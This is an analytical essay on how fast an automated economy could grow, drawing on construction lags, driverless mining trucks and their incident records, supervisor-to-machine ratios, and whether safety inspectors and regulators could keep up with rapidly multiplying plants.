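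Machinery and metals double within months in this model, because they start out so small that a modest shift in investment makes a big difference. Electricity takes longest because it is already a large industry and adding to it takes a lot of expensive equipment. Binder uses electricity as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything else needs energy.

The table shows how long electricity output takes to double and then double again, depending on how much of the economy's output people reinvest and how long new capital takes to start working. All the figures are based on the assumption that plants run day and night.

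| Share of output reinvested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 70% | 2.4 years, then 1.4 | 4.1 years, then 1.9 | 5.6 years, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6 years, then 1.9 | 4.3 years, then 2.3 | 5.8 years, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 years, then 2.8 | 5.3 years, then 3.2 | 6.7 years, then over 3.3 |

In Binder's summary for general readers, electricity doubles in about four years and again in another two. Those times fit the half-year lag and a high rate of reinvestment. The second doubling is faster because the economy makes far more machinery by then. If people reinvest only 30%, the second doubling takes well over half as long as the first. With today's operating hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even if new plants started work immediately.

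Reinvesting more than about 70% of output barely helps, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster. A government would therefore gain almost nothing by cutting its citizens' consumption further to reinvest more.

Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would not help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion worth, but most of it is housing or already in use. Binder finds that reusing it would save a few months at most, even if builders could recover nearly everything.

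Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, well before consumers benefit, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and builders. He thinks factories might hire more people during the boom, because making goods would become more profitable.

Real investors would probably be slower than the program, because they wouldn't start out knowing what to build. The first automated building projects could also take longer than later ones, because companies would still be learning how to run them. On the other hand, some of the economy's shift towards robots and machinery may already have happened by the time AI can do every job.

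### What waiting costs

Waiting slows growth even after the transition. Suppose an economy's capital would grow at a rate a if everything started working as soon as builders committed the materials. With a lag of T years, the plants that open today use materials that builders committed T years ago, when the economy was smaller and could spare less. If K(t) is the capital in use at time t, then

dK/dt = a × K(t − T)

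If capital grows steadily at a rate g, then T years ago it was exp(−gT) times what it is now. Substituting this and dividing both sides by K(t) gives

g = a × exp(−gT)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a lag reduces growth more when the economy is growing faster. With a at 0.8 and a half-year lag, a first guess of g = 0.6 makes the right-hand side 0.593. Guessing 0.593 next gives 0.595, and further guesses settle at about 0.59. The table shows results for other lags, and for an economy that would grow twice as fast without a lag.

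| Lag | Growth rate if a = 0.8 | Doubling time | Growth rate if a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 1.60 |
| Half a year | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.98 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 0.75 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.8 years | 0.54 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years | 0.32 |

An economy gains less from more productive factories when the construction lag is longer. Doubling a raises the growth rate by about 65% with a lag of half a year, but only by about a third with a lag of five years. Beyond a certain point, using AI to speed up construction would be better than using it to improve how the factories run.

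This simple equation agrees well with the detailed calculation in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. With a half-year lag for both buildings and equipment, Binder's 398 industries grow at 0.58.

Since T is an average wait, a half-year lag corresponds to about a year of construction, which is common in China, and a one-year lag to two years, which is closer to the Western norm. In Binder's transition model, an economy that reinvests half its output takes 4.3 years to double its electricity with the shorter lag and 5.8 years with the longer one. If Western countries kept their present construction times, they would fall about a year and a half behind at the start and grow more slowly afterwards.

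### Where the two studies agree

The two studies give similar numbers of robots, although Denain and Rivière estimate yearly production and Binder counts all the robots in existence. Suppose production climbs steadily from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 to 7.5 million a year three years later, which is in the middle of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, and then doubles the following year. Companies would have made about 17 million humanoids in those four years. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years, and the total in his model passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

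This is a useful check, but the starting points differ. Binder assumes from the start that AI and robots can do all the necessary work. Denain and Rivière assume that robots are good enough to sell in huge numbers while people still run the factories. If Lee were right that the last few tasks will need people for decades, Denain and Rivière's estimate would still be useful, but the period Binder models would begin much later.

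They also disagree about what is scarce. Binder's 71 industries are too broad to show a shortage of one kind of gear. Denain and Rivière would spot that shortage, but they don't ask whether there would be enough electricity.

The robots themselves would need little power. Binder assumes about one kilowatt each, so ten million running continuously would use ten gigawatts, or about 2% of American electricity. Steelworks, chip plants and data centres would use far more, but only Binder's model includes them. A serious shortage of either gears or power alone could slow the build-out, so the slower of the two forecasts is the better guide to the first few years.

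### How long Tesla's Shanghai plant took

Both studies use Tesla's car plant in Shanghai as an example of fast construction. Binder writes that Tesla built it in 168 days, while Denain and Rivière give eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. The figures are for different milestones, and neither is the time it took to finish the plant.

The 168 days were the working days from the formal application for a power supply to the first electricity, according to Yicai Global's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Powers Up*. Monika's *Tesla’s Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt* (2019) gives the same explanation.

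The confusion may have started with Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019). Its subtitle says Tesla went from permits to a finished plant in 168 working days, but the article describes that as the time until the electricity came on. The article also equates 168 working days with about six months, though they come to nearly eight at five working days a week. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Shanghai Plant Gets Hooked Up to State Grid Power Supply* does report a six-month figure from the grid company, which may have counted only part of the process.

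The eight-month figure comes from an official who ran the industrial zone. According to Electrek's *Tesla produces complete Model 3 body-in-white at Gigafactory 3* (2019), that was the time from groundbreaking to the first complete body shell, which is a car without its motor, seats or wheels. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) gives ten months until the plant was ready for production. By then, workers were making whole cars on a trial basis, but Tesla was still waiting for its manufacturing licence. The first and last dates come from Xinhua's *1st batch China-produced Tesla vehicles delivered in Shanghai* (2019).

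| Milestone | Date | Time since groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Groundbreaking | 7 January 2019 | — |
| First complete body shell | about September 2019 | 8 months |
| First electricity from the new connection | 17 October 2019 | 9 months |
| Ready for production, with trial cars | October 2019 | about 10 months |
| First cars delivered to customers | 30 December 2019 | just under 12 months |

Tesla was slightly faster with its second Shanghai plant, which makes large batteries for the electricity grid. The company began construction on 23 May 2024 and started production on 11 February 2025, less than nine months later, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation* (2025).

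Nine to twelve months is therefore a fair estimate for building a factory very quickly with strong government support. This makes little difference to Binder's main result, which already allows about a year for construction. It does weaken his suggestion that robots could cut construction to three to six months, because the Shanghai factory is no longer an example of construction in six months. Even so, building that fast would increase growth only slightly. With a month's wait for equipment, halving the average wait for buildings from six months to three raises his growth rate from 0.66 to 0.70.

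### Data centres and the wait for power

Large AI data centres show how fast companies can build when money is plentiful. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to measure how long American sites take from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Some of those times were still plans, including the shortest. Quartz (2026) reported that xAI was aiming for 12 months at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis. More recently, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites.

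Most developers wait much longer for electricity. Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that the shell of an American data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, but the average wait for power is four years. Companies that finish sooner often generate their own power. xAI, for example, brought in gas turbines around Memphis. A robot factory could do the same, but thousands of factories doing so at once would compete for turbines.

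According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, a new power station takes several years and a large transformer takes two to four years to arrive. High-voltage lines often take seven to ten years or more, partly because of permits and lawsuits. Factories next to their own power stations would avoid much of the need for new lines but would still need transformers.

Most of the wait for a transformer is time spent in the order queue. Binder estimates that making one takes about three months. He leaves the queue out of his long-run growth rates because an economy that needed more transformers would build more transformer factories. That is reasonable for the long run, but in the first years a rush of orders would make the queue longer. His transition model may leave out this delay, as it may leave out a shortage of gears.

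### Mines, and the example of China

Mines take longer to open than any factory. For those that opened in the 2010s, companies typically spent more than ten years finding and studying a deposit, nearly two years planning the mine and getting permits, and about two and a half building it. An automated build-out could start with deposits that geologists have already studied, which would save most of the first ten years. Even then, few new mines would open in the first two or three years of the build-out, so existing mines would have to produce more.

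After that, mining could still double every year despite slow construction, because companies could build more mines at once. If each mine took three years to build, seven would have to be under construction for every one in operation. That would tie up a lot of machinery, but Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so the economy could supply it.

China's recent history gives a rough idea of how quickly a country can expand its power supply. Chinese power stations generated about 1,360 terawatt-hours in 2000 and 2,870 in 2006, so their output doubled in a little over five and a half years. China used human builders and invested more than a third of its economic output in those years. Binder's model assumes robots that work day and night, half-year lags, and 30 to 50% of output reinvested, and it gives a doubling time of 4.3 to 5.3 years. That pace is ambitious for an economy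 as large as America's, but it isn't much faster than what China achieved.

China's next doubling of electricity output took about eight years, while Binder expects an automated economy to need two or three. The comparison doesn't refute his forecast, because Chinese industry still depended on workers and its demand for power grew more slowly as the country became richer. But no large economy has ever doubled its electricity output within three years.

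## What driverless mines and robotic building sites show

Mining companies have run driverless trucks commercially since 2008, so mines offer evidence on both disputes. They show how long companies took to adopt heavy machines that already worked, and how many people still had to watch them. Building sites have far fewer driverless machines, and most are recent.

### How a driverless mine works

Greater Nammuldi, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, has more than 50 trucks that drive themselves, each carrying 300 tonnes. Its owner, Rio Tinto, directs them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*.

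Staff first mark the roads, loading points and dumping points on a digital map. Software assigns each truck its next destination, and the truck follows a set route using satellite positioning. Lasers and radars at the front and back detect obstacles, such as a rock that has fallen off the truck ahead. If a truck loses contact with the network, it stops.

The company also controls where people go. A car can enter the trucks' zone only if it has a precise GPS unit and a controller has confirmed by radio that the car appears in the system. The software then surrounds the car with a virtual bubble, and trucks slow down or stop to stay out of it. A screen in the car shows the route each truck is about to take. Every vehicle has a red emergency button that can stop the system.

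A Chinese industry association proposed similar rules in March 2026, in a draft standard called *Requirements for safe operation of unmanned open-pit coal mines*. People in the trucks' zone would normally have to stay inside their vehicles. If someone without an electronic tag came too close, the truck would brake hard and alert the control room. Trucks could go no faster than 40 km/h and would have to stop work in torrential rain or moderate snow.

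A driverless truck at a mine has a much easier job than a driverless taxi, because the mining company owns the roads and decides who may use them. Robots could have the same advantage in a new factory, but not when repairing power lines or working in old buildings.

### Jobs that people still do

About 400 people work at Greater Nammuldi at any one time, although most of its trucks have no drivers. Loading is one of the main jobs people still do. A study funded by the American government, *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), concluded that driverless excavators did not appear to be coming to mines soon.

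Some machine operators no longer work in the pit. *Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations* (Li, Yuan and Zhu, 2025) describes a worker at China's Heidaigou coal mine who operates a 700-tonne shovel with a joystick from a control room. The mine also has 17 driverless trucks. But in 2026, the journalist Kris Cooper wrote that the industry had yet to prove that a whole mine could run autonomously at commercial scale.

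Digging is harder to automate than driving because it is hard to predict how a pile of broken rock will resist a bucket. *Autonomous loading of ore piles with Load-Haul-Dump machines using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the problem underground, where a tall column of blasted rock also presses down on the pile. At many underground mines, a person fills the bucket by remote control, and the loader then drives itself to the dump, empties the bucket and returns. Remote operators fill the bucket less than operators on board would, but the loaders still move more rock overall because they keep working during blasting and shift changes. By 2023, manufacturers had begun to offer automatic bucket filling.

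Many surface mines have drills that automatically bore holes for explosives, but companies were still developing driverless trucks to fill those holes when Haight and Burgess-Limerick wrote their report. Mechanics repair driverless trucks and clean their sensors, and when a truck gets stuck, a worker often has to climb in and drive it away. Under the Chinese draft, workers would check every truck's brakes, steering and sensors before each day's work, and a damaged road would stay closed until someone on the site confirmed the repair.

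Mining companies generally told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that automation had caused no redundancies, because drivers moved to other jobs and the mines needed more software and sensor specialists. This supports Lee's point that many small tasks remain after machines take over the main one. A mine like Greater Nammuldi is still far from self-sufficient after more than a decade of driverless haulage.

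The gain in output is also modest. Rio Tinto estimates that automation has raised productivity by about 15%, mostly because the machines don't pause for breaks and shift changes. Large mines already run day and night, so they have less to gain from automation than a factory that works one shift. Faster hauling also keeps excavator operators busier, and once they are loading without a pause, better trucks can't raise output further.

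### From one trial to thousands of trucks

In 2007, Rio Tinto committed $50 million to $100 million to a trial of driverless trucks. It ran the trial in 2009 and 2010 and began wider deployment in 2012 (Rio Tinto, 2014). It had 69 of the trucks by October 2015, according to Fully Loaded's *Automated mining trucks come online for Rio*. Early in 2018, Mining Magazine reported that about 20% of Rio Tinto's almost 400 trucks were driverless, or roughly 80, so the number had hardly grown in more than two years. By about 2024, Rio Tinto had more than 360 driverless trucks, or 84% of the fleet.

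Rio Tinto therefore took about 12 years to get from its first deployment to a mostly driverless fleet. The later acceleration probably came partly from converting trucks it already owned to run without drivers, instead of waiting to replace them. In September 2017 the company put a converted Komatsu truck to work, the first of its kind.

Worldwide counts come mainly from the research firm GlobalData. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a 2022 count by another firm, FutureBridge, which the table also includes. The later figures are from S&P Global (2023), the trade publication Mining Technology, and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026).

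| Date | World | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,070 | — | 706 |
| May 2023 | nearly 1,600 | — | 975 |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 927 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,024 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | — |

From July 2024 to July 2026, the world total grew at a continuous rate of about 0.50 a year, enough to double every 17 months. Nearly all of that growth was in China. The number elsewhere rose only from 1,518 to 1,841, a pace that would double it in about seven years.

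These counts are rough. They show Australia losing 48 driverless trucks between 2023 and 2024, which probably didn't happen, and the 2026 total includes trucks that are ready for autonomous driving but may still have drivers. In *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues report a higher figure for China from an official of the country's coal association. He said China's open-pit coal mines had 88 driverless vehicles in 2020 and more than 4,000 in 2025. The number therefore grew 45-fold in five years, doubling about every 11 months.

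China's trucks are often smaller. The 100 trucks at the Yimin coal mine carry 90 tonnes each, according to China Daily's *Electric trucks make mining safer in China* (2025). If all Chinese trucks carried 90 tonnes and all Australian ones 300, Australia's fleet in July 2025 could have moved about 1.6 times as much per trip as China's, with half as many trucks.

Chinese mines started later, when the technology already worked, and suppliers now often run the driverless system for the mine. The government has also pushed for automation and set a target for robots to take over at least 30% of dangerous and strenuous coal-mining jobs by 2026. Driverless trucks spread quickly even though they were not much better than people at hauling. People's Daily (2026) reports that they were 98% as productive as human drivers at one Chinese mine and 107% as productive at another.

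Analysts underestimated this growth. A forecast based on FutureBridge's data was for more than 1,800 trucks by the end of 2025, but the industry had more than twice that many by July. Mining Technology then expected close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, and GlobalData counted more than that four years early. Driverless and semi-autonomous machines still make up only about 4.2% of the world's mining trucks, surface drills and underground loaders, according to another Mining Technology article.

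Rio Tinto's experience fits Lee's view that a machine can work for years before it becomes common. China's experience fits his concession that growth becomes fairly predictable once manufacturing starts to scale up, and the pace there is close to the annual doubling Binder expects of automated industry. But driverless trucks had a head start, because factories were already making ordinary mining trucks in large numbers.

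### What has gone wrong

Western Australia's mine safety regulator publishes short accounts of the incidents companies report to it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 involving driverless trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver entered a truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. In ten, trucks lost their grip on wet roads, and another ten involved mechanical or electrical faults.

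In 2014, a driverless truck collided with a water cart at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. The control room had sent the truck around a loop towards an excavator, and it turned into the path of the cart, which was coming the other way. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the turn existed in the control software but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver had a screen for following the truck's route, but wasn't fully aware of where it was going.

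In another incident, in 2019, a communications trailer failed and two trucks stopped because cars nearby had lost contact and still had protective bubbles around them. Staff thought the trucks themselves had lost contact and sent two workers to drive them away. When somebody switched off the last of those cars, its bubble disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns and drove off just as the workers were about to climb aboard. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*.

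WorkSafe WA recommended that mines define when a truck is safe to approach and make that state easy to recognise on the spot. It also wanted them to make their networks more robust, consider moving stranded trucks by remote control and assess the risk of letting staff override safety controls. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that nothing in the system had malfunctioned when the trucks drove off. The workers had misunderstood what the trucks were waiting for, so checking each component for faults would not have revealed the danger.

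Wet roads cause trouble because driverless trucks can't detect that a road is slippery. Human drivers slow down in the rain and warn each other, but driverless trucks need people to set a lower speed limit for the affected area. One truck slid from a wet stretch of ramp onto a dry one, spun about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side. Fully Loaded reported that after one of two collisions between driverless trucks in early 2019, the regulator ordered the mine to keep adequate controls in place until the investigation ended.

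People can also trust the trucks too much. In 2018, the driver of a light vehicle failed to give way at an intersection and passed less than ten metres in front of a turning truck, which braked. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver was counting on the truck to stop. The truck might not have stopped if the road had been wet.

Driverless trucks still seem to be much safer overall. At Jimblebar, incidents of all kinds fell from 590 per million hours to 51 over the four years in which BHP introduced the trucks. Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at the others. The companies reported these figures themselves, and the sites differ in other ways, but a tenfold gap is too large to dismiss. Serious accidents can still happen. The BBC describes a driverless Rio Tinto train that hit a broken-down train shortly after the workers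 repairing it had got away.

WorkSafe WA's code of practice for driverless mines, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, covers traffic rules, training and ways to keep people apart from the machines. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think it doesn't sufficiently address how people behave around automation. For example, under the code companies should test a new system before using it, but they don't have to involve the people who will work with it.

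### How many machines one person can watch

A truck with a driver needs one person in the cab on every shift. In 2020, a controller at an Australian mine said that one person looked after about 25 driverless trucks, with help from a "builder", who maintains the digital map. About four years later, Rio Tinto's centre in Perth also had about one controller for every 25 trucks. Automation therefore greatly reduced the number of people per truck at first, but these figures don't show any further reduction.

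Haight and Burgess-Limerick give much lower numbers for other machines.

| Machine | Machines per remote operator |
|---|---|
| Haul trucks | about 25 |
| Semi-autonomous bulldozers | up to 4 |
| Drill rigs | 3 at one workstation |
| Underground loaders | 3 (crews found 4 too tiring) |

The gap depends mostly on how much of the work the operator still does. A loader operator has to fill every bucket, while a truck controller mainly deals with exceptions. If automatic bucket filling becomes reliable, one person might be able to watch many more loaders.

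Exceptions alone can keep a controller very busy. For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, Chirgwin (2021) observed seven control rooms over six years and worked as a controller for five months. She found that poor job design and training had led to a shortage of candidates. The shortage makes the remaining controllers' jobs harder, which causes more of them to burn out and leave. In other observations that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, some controllers went six hours without a break, and several had expected automation to make their work easier but found it harder.

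Some of this work is unnecessary. Companies made controllers write reports about events the software had already recorded, and field staff interrupted them by radio, telephone and in person. AI could take over much of the paperwork and sort the calls, which might let each controller oversee more trucks even if the trucks themselves did not improve.

A 2019 accident at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales is a warning against giving one person too many machines to supervise. A trainee was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a remote station and had turned to one that had stopped working. Another reversed into an excavator with a person inside, then kept ramming it as it continued towards its programmed position. The bulldozer stopped 14 seconds after the first impact because its control system registered a fault. The excavator's operator was unhurt. The trainee's screen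 showed pictures from that bulldozer, but they were small and off to one side.

A fixed ratio of controllers to trucks would become a problem if industry grew quickly. If each controller watched 25 trucks, the world's 5,684 driverless trucks would need about 230 controllers at a time, or roughly 900 with four crews to cover every shift. After ten doublings of the fleet, the four crews would need more than 900,000 controllers in total. The Chinese draft standard lists dispatchers' duties in detail but sets no limit on how many trucks one dispatcher may watch.

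Mine controllers also have a simpler task than the people who would oversee an automated industry. They manage traffic and breakdowns, and the purpose of a haul truck is clear. Their record is fairly encouraging about people's ability to stop machines, since the trucks halt when they lose contact and anyone nearby can press a stop button. Even though the trucks only carry rock, the record is less encouraging about people's ability to predict what machines will do.

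### Building sites

A haul truck may use the same road thousands of times, but a building site changes every day, and the work often ends within a year or two. Electricians, roofers and crane crews from different companies share the space, so a site manager can't keep everyone away from the machines for long. A builder also has less time to recover the cost of setting up an automated system than a quarry, which can spread it over decades. Chen and colleagues report that a Chinese limestone quarry has spent more than 60 million yuan, about $8.6 million, on automation and digital systems since 2020, and has eight driverless trucks.

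Lin Qiao, a vice president of the driverless truck company Eacon, told Tech Edition (2025) that smaller mines tend to have more complex layouts, which makes driverless trucks harder to use. Most building sites are even smaller and more complex than these mines.

Automation has gone furthest on the construction projects most like mines. At the Naruse dam in northern Japan, the construction company Kajima used driverless dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers to spread and compact the material for the dam wall. Three or four people in a control room supervised up to 14 machines, or about four each, which is similar to the number of bulldozers each person supervises in mines. The machines repeated the same few movements in an area that Kajima could close to other workers.

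Excavators have started to work without drivers. In 2025, Bedrock Robotics, a company founded by former Waymo engineers, used self-driving excavators under human supervision to load about 65,000 cubic yards of earth into human-driven trucks on a 130-acre factory site in the United States. In mines with driverless trucks, people usually still do the digging. The project suggests that Haight and Burgess-Limerick were too pessimistic about excavators, though soil is easier to dig than blasted rock.

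Solar farms also suit robots, because workers repeat the same few steps over a wide, open area. The American power company AES has a robot called Maximo that lifts panels into place. When AES announced Maximo in 2024, it said the robot could halve the time and cost of that job, and it planned to install 100 megawatts with it by 2025. That is nearly 200,000 panels, but only about 0.2% of the solar capacity the United States adds in a year.

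People still put up the frames, connect the cables and build the link to the grid. If lifting panels took a fifth of the labour on a solar farm, a robot that halved the lifting work would save only 10% of the total. Automating one task also has a limited effect at data centres, where the toolmaker DeWalt said in early 2026 that robots had drilled more than 90,000 holes in concrete floors. Faster drilling helps, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a transformer.

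An automated build-out might avoid some of these difficulties. Companies could put up thousands of nearly identical plants on empty land, reuse the same digital plans, and keep people out while the machines worked. Building sites would then be more like mines. But the first sites would still need people for most of the work, and companies would have to learn which steps to change.

### What mines suggest about general-purpose robots

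A general-purpose robot could spread faster than driverless trucks did, because one design could do many jobs in almost any industry, while a haul truck is useful only in a mine or quarry. If software trained at one site also worked at the next, each new customer would need less preparation than Rio Tinto did.

The preparation could still take years. People at one new Australian coal mine told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that their greatest challenge was training everyone on site to work safely around the trucks. Northparkes, an Australian copper and gold mine, succeeded with semi-autonomous loaders only on its third attempt, and some other mines gave up. Output usually fell for a while during the change, so projects needed strong support from senior managers. These difficulties are much what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Better AI alone would not have removed the need to redesign the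 work.

China's mines show how fast a proven machine can spread when suppliers and the government want it to. But companies are mostly still finding out whether general-purpose robots work, so Rio Tinto's early years are a better guide to those. Driverless excavators could show whether the time from trials to widespread use is shrinking, since they need to handle unpredictable material and are only now leaving the test site. If they became common in mines within five years, instead of taking as long as the trucks did, Lee's forecast of decades would look much too slow for heavy machinery, though it might still be right about robotic hands.

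## Can inspectors and regulators keep up with construction?

Controllers at a driverless mine work for the mining company and watch its trucks all day, but government inspectors visit most workplaces rarely or never. The current number of inspectors and how often they visit are a starting point for judging whether people could check what an automated industry builds.

### How often inspectors visit today

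The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and state agencies enforce safety law in most American workplaces. The trade union federation AFL-CIO counts 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces, or about one for every 7,300, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. At their current pace, federal inspectors would need 191 years to visit every workplace they are responsible for, up from 84 years in 1991.

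OSHA counted 629 federal inspectors at the end of September 2025, down from 812 a year earlier (Esola, 2026, *OSHA inspector ranks fell sharply before projected 2026 increase, agency says*). According to the law firm Jones Walker, the agency aims to fill 180 vacant posts, which would bring the total back to roughly the earlier number.

Inspections are falling too. OSHA carried out 30,283 in the 2025 financial year and planned 20,855 for 2026. If the number of workplaces stayed the same, the average time between inspections of a workplace would rise from 191 years to about 277. The average federal fine for a serious violation is $4,678, so one such fine every 191 years would cost a company an average of about $24 a year.

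The average makes inspection look weaker than it is, because many of the 12 million workplaces are shops and offices with few serious hazards, and inspectors concentrate on dangerous work. About half of OSHA's inspections in 2025 were in construction. But the agency expects 70 to 80% of its inspections in 2027 to be prompted by events such as accidents or complaints. A plant with no workers would have no worker injuries or complaints, so inspectors would have few reasons to visit. OSHA might not even have the power to inspect such a plant, since the law it enforces protects employees.

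Inspectors also need to know which sites exist and what each one has to report. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) describes an audit that found that, on average, 59% of establishments did not send OSHA their required injury reports between 2016 and 2020. OSHA couldn't tell whether an establishment had to report, so it couldn't effectively penalise those that broke the rule. A register of automated plants would be easier to keep, because such large sites are hard to hide.

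### A duty that grows with the industry

American mines have a much stricter system. The law requires the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. The country had 12,568 mines in 2025, and inspectors spent an average of 41 hours at each, according to MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026). Coal mines averaged 224 hours and other mines 21. The agency has 1,213 enforcement staff, or about one for every ten mines. That is roughly 700 times the number of inspectors per site that OSHA and the states have.

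The law fixes the number of mandatory inspections, but Congress decides how many inspectors MSHA has. In its 2027 budget request, MSHA expects rising mineral production to require more inspections, yet it asks for 46 fewer enforcement staff. The Appalachian Citizens' Law Center and 42 other organisations wrote to Congress that the agency had lost about 200 employees by early 2025 (ACLC, 2026). The head of MSHA had told a committee that inspectors were travelling and working overtime to finish the mandatory inspections.

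An agency under this kind of pressure may also report more work than it has done. The National Law Review describes an audit that found MSHA left nearly 1,600 mandatory inspections unfinished between 2018 and 2021, while reporting a completion rate of nearly 100%. The false reporting is more worrying than the shortfall, which was probably less than 2% of the required inspections. Two visits a year to about 12,700 mines add up to more than 100,000 over four years.

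The mine law has therefore worked fairly well, but in an industry with slightly fewer mines than in 2019. If the number of mines doubled every year, MSHA would need about 9,700 enforcement staff after three years and 1.2 million after ten. Automation would leave many people looking for work, so finding recruits might be easier than it sounds, but training them in time would be harder. If training took two years, people who started today would qualify when there were four times as many mines.

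Mine inspectors who find an imminent danger can also order everyone out of the area immediately, whereas OSHA has to ask a court. But the order applies to people, so, read literally, it would not stop machines from digging in a mine with no miners.

### What happens when sites multiply

Suppose every site gets one visit a year at first. If the number of sites doubles every D years and the number of inspectors grows by a fraction h each year, the average inspection interval after t years, in years, is

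T = 2<sup>t/D</sup> / (1 + h)<sup>t</sup>

If the number of sites doubles every year, the interval between inspections grows from one year to eight after three years with no new inspectors, or to about six with 10% more inspectors each year.

| Sites double every | After 3 years, same inspectors | After 3 years, 10% more a year | After 5 years, same inspectors | After 5 years, 10% more a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
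| 6 months | 64 years | 48 years | 1,024 years | 636 years |
| 1 year | 8 years | 6 years | 32 years | 20 years |
| 2 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 years | 15 months | 11 months | 17 months | 11 months |

Modest hiring would be enough at the pace Lee expects, but would make little difference at the pace Binder calculates. The table also overstates how well inspectors would keep up, because it assumes the number of sites stays fixed from then on. If sites keep doubling every year, eight new plants would open for every inspection in the fourth year, and most plants would never be inspected.

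Even a regulator that somehow managed a yearly visit to every plant would be out of date. The share of plants built since the last round of visits is

1 − 2<sup>−T/D</sup>

where T is now the time between rounds. With yearly visits and yearly doubling, half of all plants are newer than the last round. If plants double every six months, three quarters are. To keep the share down to a tenth with yearly doubling, inspectors would have to complete a round every eight weeks.

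If companies build larger plants, output could double without the number of sites doubling. Inspectors would then make fewer trips but have more to check on each visit.

If companies build many copies of the same plant, inspectors can learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose 5% of the copies have a serious fault that an inspector would recognise. The chance that 59 randomly chosen plants are all free of the fault is then 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 5%. If inspectors visit 59 and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the plants have the fault, whether there are a thousand plants or a million.

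Sampling works well for finding common faults, like a badly designed machine guard. It would almost certainly miss one plant in a million that somebody had secretly adapted to make weapons. It also fails if AI changes each plant a little after it opens, because inspectors can then learn less about the other plants from the ones they sample.

### Building ahead of permission

Inspectors can only help if somebody acts on what they find. In 2024 xAI, now part of SpaceX, brought gas turbines to its first Memphis data centre without air permits because the grid couldn't supply enough power in time. County officials held that the turbines were temporary and needed no permit for the first year. In spring 2025 an environmental law group photographed the site from the air with a thermal camera and found 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat. That July, about a year after the first turbines arrived,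 the county gave xAI a permit for 15.

xAI powered its second data centre, Colossus 2, with turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators again let them run as temporary equipment. In July 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported that regulators' emails showed how many there were. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing under the Clean Air Act. The lawsuit alleges that the turbines emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

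The federal government took xAI's side in a lawsuit over gas turbines at the company's data centre. In June, DiGangi's *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (2026) reported that the Defense Department considered the data centre critical to national security and that the military had used xAI's Grok model to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. In October a judge rejected the government's request to dismiss the suit. Earthjustice, in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), welcomed the ruling and called such lawsuits a backstop, and often a last resort, when regulators fail to act.

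On 30 October the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The case can continue, but the court has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

More inspectors would have made little difference in Southaven, because the regulators already knew about the turbines. They had accepted an exemption that a judge later doubted, and a private organisation brought the challenge. By then the data centre was doing work that the military wanted, which made it hard to close. An automated plant could become just as hard to close within months of opening. Courts are also slow compared with the industry Binder forecasts, which could double in size before a judge decided whether to hear a case.

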